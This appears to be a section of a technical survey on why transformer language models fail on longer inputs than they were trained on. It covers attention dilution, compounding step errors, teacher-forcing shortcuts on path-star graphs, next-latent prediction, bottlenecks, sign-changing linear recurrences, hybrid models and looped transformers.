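The order of the items doesn't matter in this task, so unfamiliar positions can't explain the failures. The second row shows the same trained networks with a formula added afterwards that sharpens attention when it is too spread out. The gain is statistically significant on the larger sets but small, so dilution is probably only part of the problem. When more items are drawn from the same range, the two largest also get closer together than they usually were in training. The network may then give the wrong item the highest score,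 which sharper attention can't correct.

The formula helped more when a model could adapt to it. Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B to run thirty classical algorithms, such as sorting, and the version with sharpened attention did better on nearly all of them.

More recent remedies increase the gap as the input grows. *Scalable Softmax*, a method that *TabICLv2* (2026) describes, multiplies the scores by s·log n, where s is a learned number. This turns e^δ into n^(sδ), so the weight of the relevant token becomes

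n^(sδ) / (n^(sδ) + n)

which approaches one as n grows, provided that sδ is greater than 1. If sδ is 2, the token keeps more than 99.99% of the weight among 100,000 competitors. According to the same paper, a 2025 analysis by Chen and colleagues shows that scaling by log n is necessary to keep attention sharp.

Another approach gives irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the α-entmax function can do this, so that k equally relevant tokens keep a weight of about 1/k each at any length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) blames dilution for failures to find documents in inputs of around a million tokens. It tests length-dependent scaling and a method that selects a shortlist of documents and attends only to those. Making attention sharper risks the opposite failure. *SSA* (2025) describes how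 inputs that represent large numbers can produce such large scores that all the attention goes to a single token, relevant or not.

Dilution is gradual, so it can't easily explain abrupt failures just beyond the training length. With the average gap in Gemma 2B, going from 40 to 45 tokens lowers the largest possible weight only from 88% to 87%, but Liu and colleagues' transformers became much less accurate over a similar range. Nevermann and Gros's models failed at new delays even though the number of tokens stayed the same. Dilution also doesn't explain why Qwen3.8-27B could hardly ever combine two rearrangements when it answered immediately. In tasks such as parity, a head has to average over the whole input anyway, so the more relevant difficulty is how sensitive the answer is to each bit.

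### Small errors that add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p and errors are independent, it completes t steps without an error with probability p^t. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is about 37%. At 99.9%, it is about 90%. The number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is approximately

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore make a model look as if it has gained a new ability on long tasks.

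*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether errors behave this way. Language models were given a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model was given the method and had the dictionary in its input, and its previous answer contained the total so far, so the task required no planning or hidden state.

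Of the main models Sinha and colleagues tested, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Without written reasoning, though, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than even chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. If its error rate had been constant, its accuracy would have been about 95% on every turn, but its accuracy on the first turn was well above that. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. This decline was not just due to wrong totals being carried forward, because an addition counted as correct if it was right relative to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

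To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They always measured accuracy at turn 100, so the length of the conversation stayed the same. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the next addition was. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they too did worse when the history contained errors. Each error therefore makes the next more likely, at least in models that answer directly.

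A model that used only the latest total and the new number would be unaffected by mistakes from fifty turns earlier. These models had that compact state available, but their updates also depended on the rest of the history. When Sinha and colleagues removed the earlier turns from the input, the effect weakened. The effect therefore comes partly from a failure to rely on the compact state, which links it to the missing-state hypothesis.

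Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer were unaffected by earlier errors, even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this could be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, or because earlier reasoning was removed from the input. Written reasoning also let models do more additions in one turn. In tests of two models that are now out of date, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers when answering directly, while GPT-5 with reasoning managed 2,176.

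Studies of AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, also find that errors are not independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that real runs tend to either go well or derail badly, though it considers constant, independent errors a useful baseline. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as clean, containing an error the agent could still fix, or permanently failed. In this model, long-term success depends mainly on how often the agent notices and repairs its errors. In 2,518 recorded runs that the paper discusses, agents rarely caught their own mistakes. Most of this evidence is observational, so harder tasks could be causing both the first error and the later ones.

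The kind of error also determines whether repetition helps. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step would complete a 196-step task, such as the MD5 calculation in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, in about 14% of attempts. Taking the majority of three independent answers at every step would raise accuracy per step to 99.97% and the success rate to 94%. The MD5 study used this kind of voting to make its arithmetic reliable. But *LEAD* found that a single step on which a model is consistently wrong makes success practically impossible, even with majority voting, because the repeated answers contain the same mistake.

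Errors also accumulate in models that carry a state, as in the recurrent networks whose states drifted on long inputs. Accumulation explains little about failures that occur at the first step or when a transformer gives its whole answer in a single pass. It also can't explain why accuracy drops at exactly the length where the training data ended, unless the error rate per step changes there for some other reason.

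### When training supplies too much of the answer

Standard training uses teacher forcing, in which a language model predicts each token of a text from the correct earlier tokens rather than from its own predictions. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to plan, and they designed a small task to show how.

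The task uses a path-star graph, in which several separate arms of equal length lead away from a start node. The model receives the connections in random order, together with the start node and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write the path from start to goal. Here is an example with two arms:

- first arm: 7 → 3 → 9 → 4
- second arm: 7 → 5 → 2 → 8

If the start is 7 and the goal is 8, the answer is 7 5 2 8. The only difficult token is the 5, because two connections leave node 7. The model can find it by working backwards from 8, because 2 leads to 8 and 5 leads to 2.

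Teacher forcing makes the other tokens easy. When the model has to predict the 2, its input already contains the correct 5, so it only needs to find the connection that starts with 5. The same method gives the 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the cheat, most of the tokens in the answer no longer train it to do the backward search.

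The model then has to learn the entire search from the first choice alone. This is hard because a partly correct search usually gives the same useless answer as a completely wrong one. If there were ten possible operations at each of five steps, training would have to find one combination out of 100,000 with no sign of getting closer. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of steps.

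The researchers trained a small transformer, GPT-2 Large and Mamba on up to 200,000 graphs of a given shape. The models fitted the training examples, but on new graphs of the same shape their accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of arms, the same as choosing an arm at random. To check for the cheat, they gave the models a randomly chosen first node. Except on some graphs with many arms, the models nearly always followed the arm starting at that node to its end, even if it didn't lead to the goal.

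Even models trained from scratch learned the task when the researchers wrote the path backwards, from goal to start, which makes every token a single lookup. In another version, the researchers replaced the earlier parts of the answer with uninformative tokens during training, which made the cheat impossible. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't fit even the training data.

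Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes the conclusion that next-token prediction is at fault. He trained small transformers on a constant supply of new graphs, which prevented memorization, and confirmed that they still failed. Several small changes let them learn the task with teacher forcing, including hiding some of the earlier answer tokens, mixing arms of different lengths, and naming a random node on the correct arm as the goal instead of always the last one.

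Changing the goal is especially informative because it leaves the cheat fully available. Suppose the goal is sometimes 5, sometimes 2 and sometimes 8. When it is 5, the first node to choose is the goal itself. When it is 2, the model has to work back one step, and when it is 8, two steps. Frydenlund's explanation is that training succeeds when the data contain these easier parts of the search, whether or not the model can also cheat.

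He also questions whether the task is about planning. In one experiment, the models had to write down the first and last node of every arm in a fixed order, so they didn't have to choose between arms. They identified the right nodes at one end but could not match them with those at the other. The difficulty therefore seems to be following several connections within one pass, which is similar to the two-step lookup that Altabaa and colleagues' transformers could barely learn.

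None of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the arms became longer and more numerous, and he leaves open why the task must be broken into easier parts. But his results refute the strong claim that teacher forcing makes the task impossible to learn. Supplying correct earlier tokens can still remove most of the useful training signal, which the data must then provide in some other way.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) still attributes the failure to the next-token objective. That claim is hard to reconcile with Frydenlund's results unless it refers only to the original form of the task. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) finds that predicting several tokens ahead can lead a two-layer transformer to work back from the goal. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token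 prediction failed on graphs with five arms of length five, while training a model to predict the order of upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy. The next-latent training of Teoh and colleagues also gives close to 100% accuracy on these graphs.

This account doesn't fully explain out-of-distribution failure, because the path-star models failed on graphs of the same shape and size as those in training. It explains how training can favour the wrong method, but not why a method that works at familiar lengths breaks at longer ones. Mamba failed too, so access to every past token can't be the reason for the failure.

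### Predictions that would separate the accounts

Position and dilution explain how a lookup goes wrong, and the missing-state hypothesis explains why the model relied on a lookup, so both explanations can be true of the same failure. Separating them requires tests in which only one could apply.

| Test | Expected if the rival explanation is right | Expected if missing state is the cause |
|---|---|---|
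| Add more swaps without changing the length of the text | Position or dilution: accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
| Put errors in the earlier history but keep the current state correct | Independent errors: the next step is unaffected | The next step becomes less accurate |
| Train a transformer and a recurrent network with the same objective and data | Objective: both fail | Only the transformer fails |

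For the first test, researchers could train a model on texts of a fixed length that scatter 2 to 10 swaps of five objects among neutral sentences, then test it on texts of the same length with 20 or 40 swaps. The training data would have to place swaps at every position and at a wide range of distances. A fall in accuracy would be inconclusive, because the new sequences might combine swaps in ways that the training data don't cover. But if accuracy held, the usual failure on longer texts would have to come from position or dilution. To distinguish these, researchers could add neutral sentences before the first swap. This adds tokens competing for attention without changing the distances between swaps or from the last swap to the question. With rotary codes or ALiBi, which depend only on distance, any new errors would point to dilution.

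Sinha and colleagues' altered histories come close to the second test, and the models that answered directly behaved as the missing-state hypothesis predicts. A stricter test would correct the latest total in every history but leave the older errors. It would also compare models trained to use the latest state with otherwise identical models without that training.

The results of the third test differ by task. Both architectures failed on path-star graphs, which suggests that the training signal was the cause. In the earlier experiments on parity and modular addition with a label at every step, recurrent networks generalized to longer inputs and transformers did not. The objective alone can't explain that difference, but it could come from architectural differences other than access to past tokens.

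## What happens when state is built in or trained for

If transformers fail because they lack a compact state, giving them one should reduce the failures. Researchers have tried this by changing the training loss, by limiting how much information from earlier tokens can reach the answer, and by adding recurrence to the architecture. Almost all of these changes affect more than the state, so an improvement may have another cause.

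### Training a transformer to predict its next state

Teoh and colleagues leave the transformer as it is and add a small second network, f, during training. Let h_t be the transformer's final-layer vector at position t. The small network receives h_t and the next token, and has to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector:

ĥ_(t+1) = f(h_t, x_(t+1))

This has the form of an update rule. The method, next-latent prediction, adds up three losses:

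- The token loss is the ordinary one, −log p(x_(t+1) | h_t).
- The state loss measures the distance between the predicted vector ĥ_(t+1) and the actual vector h_(t+1).
- The distribution loss measures how much the next-token probabilities computed from ĥ_(t+1) differ from those computed from h_(t+1).

The state loss treats h_(t+1) as a fixed target. Otherwise the transformer could lower this loss by making its vectors easier to predict, in the extreme case by making them all alike. Training can also run f several times in a row, feeding each predicted vector back in with the true next token. After training, the transformer generates text in the usual way, without f.

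The sequences ACA and BCB show why the state loss matters. In the perfect next-token predictor that Hu and colleagues constructed, A and B both produce the vector (−1, 1), while AC produces (1, −1) and BC produces (1, 1). The small network receives (−1, 1) and C in both cases, so it must give the same output for both. The best single output is (1, 0), which is wrong both times. Removing this error without merging the vectors for AC and BC requires giving A and B different vectors. The gradient of the state loss passes through f into h_1, so training now pushes h_1 to retain the first letter, even though the next token is always C.

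Teoh and colleagues prove the general result. They assume that training perfectly achieves two conditions:

- Next-token consistency: h_t gives the same next-token probabilities as the full history.
- Transition consistency: h_t and the next token together determine h_(t+1) as well as the full history does.

Then h_t must be a belief state. The proof works backwards from the end of the sequence. At the second-to-last position only one token remains, and the vector predicts it correctly by next-token consistency. If h_(t+1) is a belief state, then h_t is too, because from h_t alone we can sample the next token, use f to get h_(t+1), and sample the rest from there. Running f for a single step is enough for this argument.

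The theorem guarantees that the vector contains enough information, but not that it excludes unnecessary information. A vector that encoded the entire history, with "append the new token" as its update rule, would satisfy both conditions, yet two equivalent histories could produce different vectors. In practice, the vector's limited width discourages this, as does the limited power of f, a three-layer feed-forward network in these experiments. Teoh and colleagues warn that if f could attend to all earlier vectors, it could look up what it needed and the pressure to compress would disappear.

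### How much it improves behaviour

They compared next-latent prediction with ordinary training and with multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict several future tokens. In the table, d is the number of further tokens the model predicts in multi-token prediction, or the number of times f runs in a row in next-latent prediction.

| Test | Ordinary | Multi-token | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|
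| Taxi routes, compression (d = 8) | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Taxi routes, effective rank (d = 8) | 160 | 58 | 53 |
| Taxi routes, valid with 75% detours (d = 8) | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Countdown (d = 1) | 33.1% | 39.2% | 54.8% |
| Countdown (d = 8) | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Language benchmarks, average (d = 2) | 58.82 | 58.69 | 59.21 |
| Perplexity on the training corpus (d = 2) | 10.52 | 11.00 | 10.88 |

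The taxi models were trained on random walks through Manhattan. Compression here measures whether a model continues equivalent histories in the same way. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the final-layer vectors use. All the models were trained for six epochs and tested only on planning fairly short routes, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of Vafa and colleagues.

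Next-latent prediction was best on compression and rank, but multi-token prediction made the model just as robust to detours without improving its compression score. Better compression therefore can't be the only way to make a model robust to detours. The compression test is also strict enough that a modest difference in score may reflect small differences in prediction.

In Countdown, a model combines four numbers to reach a target. From 14, 83, 88 and 91, for example, it can reach 23 by writing 83 − 14 = 69, then 91 − 88 = 3, then 69 / 3 = 23. The researchers held out a tenth of the target numbers for testing. At d = 1, next-latent prediction did far better than multi-token prediction, but at d = 8 the difference was only 1.4 percentage points. Most invalid equations came last, when a model that couldn't reach the target wrote a false equation to finish. The difficulty is choosing a first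 equation that lets the last one reach the target. Because the intermediate results are already in the text, the improvement is stronger evidence of planning than of state tracking.

In an ablation at d = 1, the model solved 50.7% of the Countdown problems when only the state loss was added to ordinary training, and 38.2% when only the distribution loss was added. Predicting the vector itself accounts for most of the gain at this horizon.

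On path-star graphs, next-latent prediction scored close to 100% on all three shapes tested, including one with seven arms of six nodes each, not counting the start node. The Belief State Transformer, an earlier method by Hu and colleagues that trains a second transformer to read the sequence backwards, did well on the two easier shapes but not on this one. Next-latent prediction also greatly improved Mamba on graphs with five arms of four nodes. Since Mamba already carries its past forward in a fixed-size state, at least part of the benefit probably comes from a richer training signal. The next latent vector provides more information than a single correct token because it determines a whole probability distribution and has itself been shaped by the prediction of later vectors.

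The results for ordinary language were much weaker. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The average score over eight benchmarks rose by 0.39 points at d = 2 and fell very slightly at d = 1. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, was slightly worse than with ordinary training. These benchmarks mostly consist of short questions about language and general knowledge, so they would show little benefit even if the models tracked state better.

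The vectors in the language model did become predictable over several steps. From one vector, f can draft several tokens for the transformer to check. On passages from books, the transformer accepted an average of 4.86 drafted tokens at a time, in addition to the next token, although f had run only twice in a row during training. This made text generation about 3.3 times faster. These results are better evidence than the benchmark scores that the vectors support an update rule, at least for a few tokens.

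### The update rule outlasts the transformer

In a small experiment, Teoh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a million sequences of 12 even rearrangements of five objects (the A5 task) and tested them on sequences of 36. The transformer with next-latent training did better than the ordinary one at up to 12 rearrangements, but both failed beyond that.

They then ran f on its own. The transformer supplied the vector for the first rearrangement, and f computed every later vector from the one before. f was more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36, even though it has only 2.6 million parameters and the transformer has 6.4 million. During training, f had only predicted one step ahead from vectors that the transformer computed.

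The training had evidently produced a good update rule, but at every position the transformer still computed the state from the stored keys and values of the whole sequence instead of using the rule. This supports the view that step-by-step updating helps with longer inputs. It also shows that a transformer can learn vectors consistent with an update rule without applying that rule to compute them.

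The transformer may also have failed because it had too few layers. Two layers are not enough for an associative scan over 36 changes, and an ordinary two-layer transformer failed even when trained directly on that length. To separate the effect of depth from that of the update method, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with enough layers for the longer sequences and see whether f still works on longer sequences than the transformer does.

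### When the right summary doesn't help

A more direct way to give a model a compact state is to block its access to everything else. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024; ICML 2025), Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues did this for tasks in which a model learns a rule from examples in its input.

In the simplest task, each example pairs a vector x with a number y = z·x, where z is a hidden list of weights that stays the same within one input. If z is (2, −1), then x = (3, 1) gives y = 5. A model can work out z and apply it to a new x, called the query. It could also average the y values of the examples most similar to the query. This memory-based shortcut should fail on queries far from all the examples.

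Mittal and colleagues trained two versions of a transformer with similar numbers of parameters. In the ordinary version, the query could attend to every example. In the bottleneck version, one network compressed the examples into a short vector, and another network received only that vector and the query. The researchers tested both versions on queries drawn from a distribution three times as wide as in training.

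In the regression tasks, both versions did much worse on these queries, and the bottleneck version was slightly worse than the ordinary one. But the bottleneck version had usually found the right summary. In most tasks, a linear probe could read the hidden weights from the short vector, and changing that vector changed the predictions in the correct way. Adding a loss that rewarded accurate weights made almost no difference.

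The errors came mostly from the next stage, the second network. Replacing it with the true formula, in this case the product z·x, restored accuracy on distant queries and solved most of the tasks. A network that has learned to multiply only over a narrow range of x can give wrong answers outside that range, however accurate its weights are. One exception was a set of tasks in which z was itself a small neural network. The true formula did badly on these, probably because z couldn't be inferred precisely enough from the examples.

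This is strong evidence that a correct compact summary isn't sufficient for generalization, but weaker evidence about the failures on long sequences. The examples in each input came from the same distribution as in training and only the query changed, so the test mainly challenged the part of the network that uses the summary. The order of the examples also didn't matter, and the model never had to update z. On three reasoning tasks that recombined familiar parts, such as the pattern puzzles used in IQ tests, both versions generalized fairly well, so there was little for the bottleneck to improve.

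A bottleneck can also keep the wrong information. In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on random walks through a room of 15 by 20 cells. The agent could observe only four symbols, so many cells looked the same, and one patch of 16 cells appeared twice. After each step, the bottleneck replaced the transformer's output vector with the nearest of 1,000 learned codes. If each code stood for one cell, counting the transitions between codes would give a map of the room.

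| Model | Next observation correct | Improvement over fallback route |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 99.0% | 29.5% |
| LSTM | 98.9% | 32.0% |
| Bottleneck, predicting one observation | 98.9% | 6.6% |
| Bottleneck, predicting three observations | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Bottleneck, also predicting the next code | 98.7% | 99.2% |

The last column shows how well each model could plan routes. The bottleneck models passed their maps to a separate route-finding program, while the ordinary transformer and the LSTM had to simulate possible walks. All five models predicted the next observation almost equally well.

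With one-step prediction, the bottleneck gave different cells the same code if their neighbours looked alike. This didn't raise the training loss, because the cells differed only in what the agent would observe two or more steps later. When the model had to predict three observations, or the next code, separating the cells lowered the loss. The size limit therefore made the state compact, but the training objective determined whether it was correct. Here too, the transformer computed each code from the full history, and the researchers constructed the update rule afterwards by counting.

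### Learning what to remember

Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sliding Windows*, let an agent choose which observations to keep. Reinforcement learning agents are usually given their last k observations, which fails if something important happened earlier. This agent also has k memory slots, but at every step it takes one action in the environment and another that selects which stored observation to drop. It learns both from the same reward.

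In their main test, a green or red signal at the start of an otherwise grey corridor indicates which way the agent should turn at the end. An agent that keeps only recent observations needs a window as long as the corridor, while the selective agent needs two slots, one for the signal and one for the current observation. The researchers trained agents in corridors of length 16 and tested them at length one million. Two slots were still enough, whichever type of neural network the agent used.

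This is a fixed-size memory with an update rule, and it generalizes extremely well. But it also fixes the network's input at two observations, so a longer corridor adds no unfamiliar positions and no extra tokens to compete for attention. Either of these could cause an ordinary transformer to fail at length one million.

The two slots also hold less information than a belief state. In a corridor with three steps left, an agent that remembers "green" and sees grey can't tell whether the reward is one, two or three steps away. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%, the agent's estimate is the average over the three possibilities, about 0.81, while the true value three steps away is about 0.73. The estimate is wrong, but the agent still acts optimally because the correct action is the same in all three places. A system that only has to act well can therefore use a smaller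 summary than one that has to predict everything that follows.

Selection works here because the answer depends on a single observation. A memory that stores only copies cannot directly hold a running total, or an arrangement of five objects that never appeared in the input. The system has to compute these and store the results.

### An update that can change sign

Linear recurrent models do this with a matrix. In the update rule of Gated DeltaNet, α sets how much of the old state remains and β sets the strength of the write:

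S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

Let m be the value that the matrix holds under the key k. Multiplying both sides of the update by k gives

m_t = α_t (1 − β_t) m_(t-1) + β_t v_t

If α is 1, β is 2 and v is 0, the stored value changes sign.

That is enough for parity. Start with +1, change the sign whenever a 1 arrives, and do nothing when a 0 arrives:

| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
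|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Factor 1 − β | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Stored value | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The final value is +1, so the number of ones is even.

To see why a non-negative factor doesn't work, suppose that every 1 turns the stored value m into am + b, with a between 0 and 1. On a string made up entirely of ones,

m_(t+1) − m_t = a (m_t − m_(t-1))

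Each change has the same sign as the one before, so the value can't alternate between rising and falling the way parity requires. If a is less than 1, the value levels off, and eventually the computer can't distinguish odd positions from even ones. If a is 1, the value grows by b each time, which is the counting method again and has the same problem of deciding which counts are odd.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved the limit for linear recurrent networks in general, although constructions that exploit rounding errors can get around it. Sign changes alone are not enough for some tasks. Counting modulo 3, for example, needs a cycle of three states, but repeated sign changes produce a cycle of only two. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes DeltaProduct, a design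 that makes several such updates per token. Two reflections in different directions combine into a rotation, and three rotations by 120 degrees return the state to its starting point.

Siems and colleagues trained two DeltaNets on Python sessions. The models differed only in whether the factor could be negative, and only the one that allowed negative values learned the task. A compact state therefore doesn't help on this task without a suitable update rule.

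In practice the factor doesn't quite reach −1. Chung and colleagues use a version in which β stays strictly between 0 and 2 and the factor is α(1 − β). If a network learned a factor of −0.999, the stored value would shrink to about 0.37 after a thousand ones, and with −0.99 to 0.00004. The sign would still be right, but later layers would have to read it from a very small number.

Allowing negative factors doesn't seem to harm language modelling. Grazzi and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models that allow them, and training was stable. The models were competitive with others on ordinary text and showed some promise on code and mathematics.

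### Mixing recurrence with attention

Hybrid models are designed to combine a running state with exact recall. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) distinguishes two common designs. Griffin and Samba add attention over a sliding window of recent tokens to their recurrent layers, while Jamba and the Nemotron models add a few layers with attention over the whole input.

Many questions require both tracking state and looking up stored details. Suppose a document lists the contents of a hundred rooms and then describes how five people swap rooms, and the question is what is in Anna's room. To answer, a model has to track five positions through the swaps, then look up one entry in a list too long to fit in a small state. Mozer and colleagues report that Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that mixing Gated DeltaNet layers with attention layers gives more power than either type alone, in theory and in practice.

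The pretrained hybrids scored at chance on StateBench swaps, which shows that a model can be capable of tracking state without doing so. Tracking may improve predictions on ordinary web text too rarely for models to learn it. If most training questions are about things that never change, like the contents of the hundred rooms, the attention layers can answer them alone.

### Running the same layers repeatedly

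Looping a transformer's layers adds depth but, as Mozer and colleagues point out, doesn't let it track state indefinitely. If position 1 has its state after loop 1, position 2 can use that state in loop 2, and position 3 can use the result in loop 3. With 32 loops, state passed along this way reaches position 32 at most. A scan would need fewer loops, but their number would still have to grow with the input's length.

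*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern. Each input describes a small machine with four to eight states, followed by up to 32 symbols. The model must give the machine's state and output after each symbol. It loops through a two-layer block once per symbol, and every position can attend to the machine's description and all earlier symbols. In the trained models, the answer at position k first became correct at loop k.

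The researchers then tested whether later positions used these states. They took two inputs that described the same machine and shared all but the first eight symbols. At loop 8, they copied the vector at position 8 from one run into the other and left everything else unchanged. If the model carries its state forward, the second run should continue as though it had been in the first run's state. In all 237 pairs where this would change the answers, the states and outputs at positions 9 to 32 followed the copied state exactly, each read at the loop where it first appeared. The same was true in each of ten models.

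Of the transformer experiments described so far, this one demonstrates state updating most clearly. The edits to Othello-GPT changed a prediction at the same position, whereas here one edited vector determined 24 further updates, even though the model could still look up the original symbols. The training schedule encouraged this behaviour because it included every shorter length with a matching number of loops, which directly required position k to be correct at loop k.

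Models sometimes reached a correct state and then lost it when run for more loops. In models trained only on the answer at the final position, accuracy on the same 32-symbol inputs fell from 100% at loop 32 to 61% at loop 33 and 22% at loop 64. When training checked one randomly chosen position per example, 99.8% of the final answers were still correct at loop 64. Checking random positions forced the model to keep earlier answers readable while it computed later ones. Varying the number of loops in training also helped.

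Even the models that kept their answers had trouble reusing the vectors that held those answers. Zhou and colleagues froze the vector at each position as soon as its answer was correct and let the others continue. In the models trained on randomly chosen positions, accuracy at the end of the sequence fell from 100% to 4.1%. Freezing each vector two loops later restored accuracy to 99.8%. The answer was readable before later positions could use the vector, and a probe would have missed this because it would have found the correct state at both times. The vector might also carry information about timing or order that later positions need, and the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

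The models also generalized to inputs twice as long as any in training. With 64 symbols and 96 loops, models trained on randomly chosen positions got 82.7% of final answers right. Models trained with a random number of loops got 93.0%, although they retained answers slightly less well on the shorter inputs. These transformers had full access to past tokens, so applying one update rule repeatedly can overcome at least some of the usual length failures without restricting memory. The evidence comes from small machines and mostly from one architecture.

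### The price of carrying a state

Mozer and colleagues argue that a model with an arbitrary update rule has to process its input in order during training, because it can't compute s_t without s_(t-1). The looped models have a similar limitation, since they need one pass through the block for every symbol. This would be prohibitively slow on texts of 100,000 tokens.

Linear recurrent models avoid the problem because their updates combine. If one step turns S into A₁S + B₁ and the next turns the result into A₂S + B₂, the two together turn S into

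A₂A₁S + (A₂B₁ + B₂)

Linear state updates combine into a single update of the same form, so an associative scan can process the whole sequence in a small number of rounds. Updates that apply a nonlinear function at every step generally can't be combined this compactly. But the nonlinear function also lets a recurrent network correct small errors in its state, so there is a tradeoff between parallel processing and error correction.

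Next-latent prediction partly avoids this problem. The small network f is nonlinear, but during training the transformer supplies all its starting vectors at once, so f can learn one-step updates at every position in parallel. Teoh and colleagues' language models trained at 3.09 steps per second both without next-latent prediction and with it at d = 1. Training slowed to 1.73 steps per second at d = 8, compared with 0.89 for the Belief State Transformer. But this speed depends on the transformer computing the states, and if it is too shallow to compute them correctly on the training sequences, f can't learn anything useful from them.

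A fixed-size state also limits recall. In a DeltaNet layer, two stored values interfere unless their keys are perpendicular. If each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can all be perpendicular to one another, so one state matrix can keep at most 128 values completely separate. More heads and layers add capacity, but the total doesn't grow with the length of the input.

Mozer and colleagues suggest pretraining an ordinary transformer in parallel and introducing recurrence only in a later stage, or updating the state once per sentence instead of once per token. Both would save a great deal of computation. But a model that has already learned to answer by lookup may not start to rely on a new recurrent path, and the pretrained hybrids give some reason to doubt that it would. The later training would probably have to include many tasks that lookup alone can't solve.
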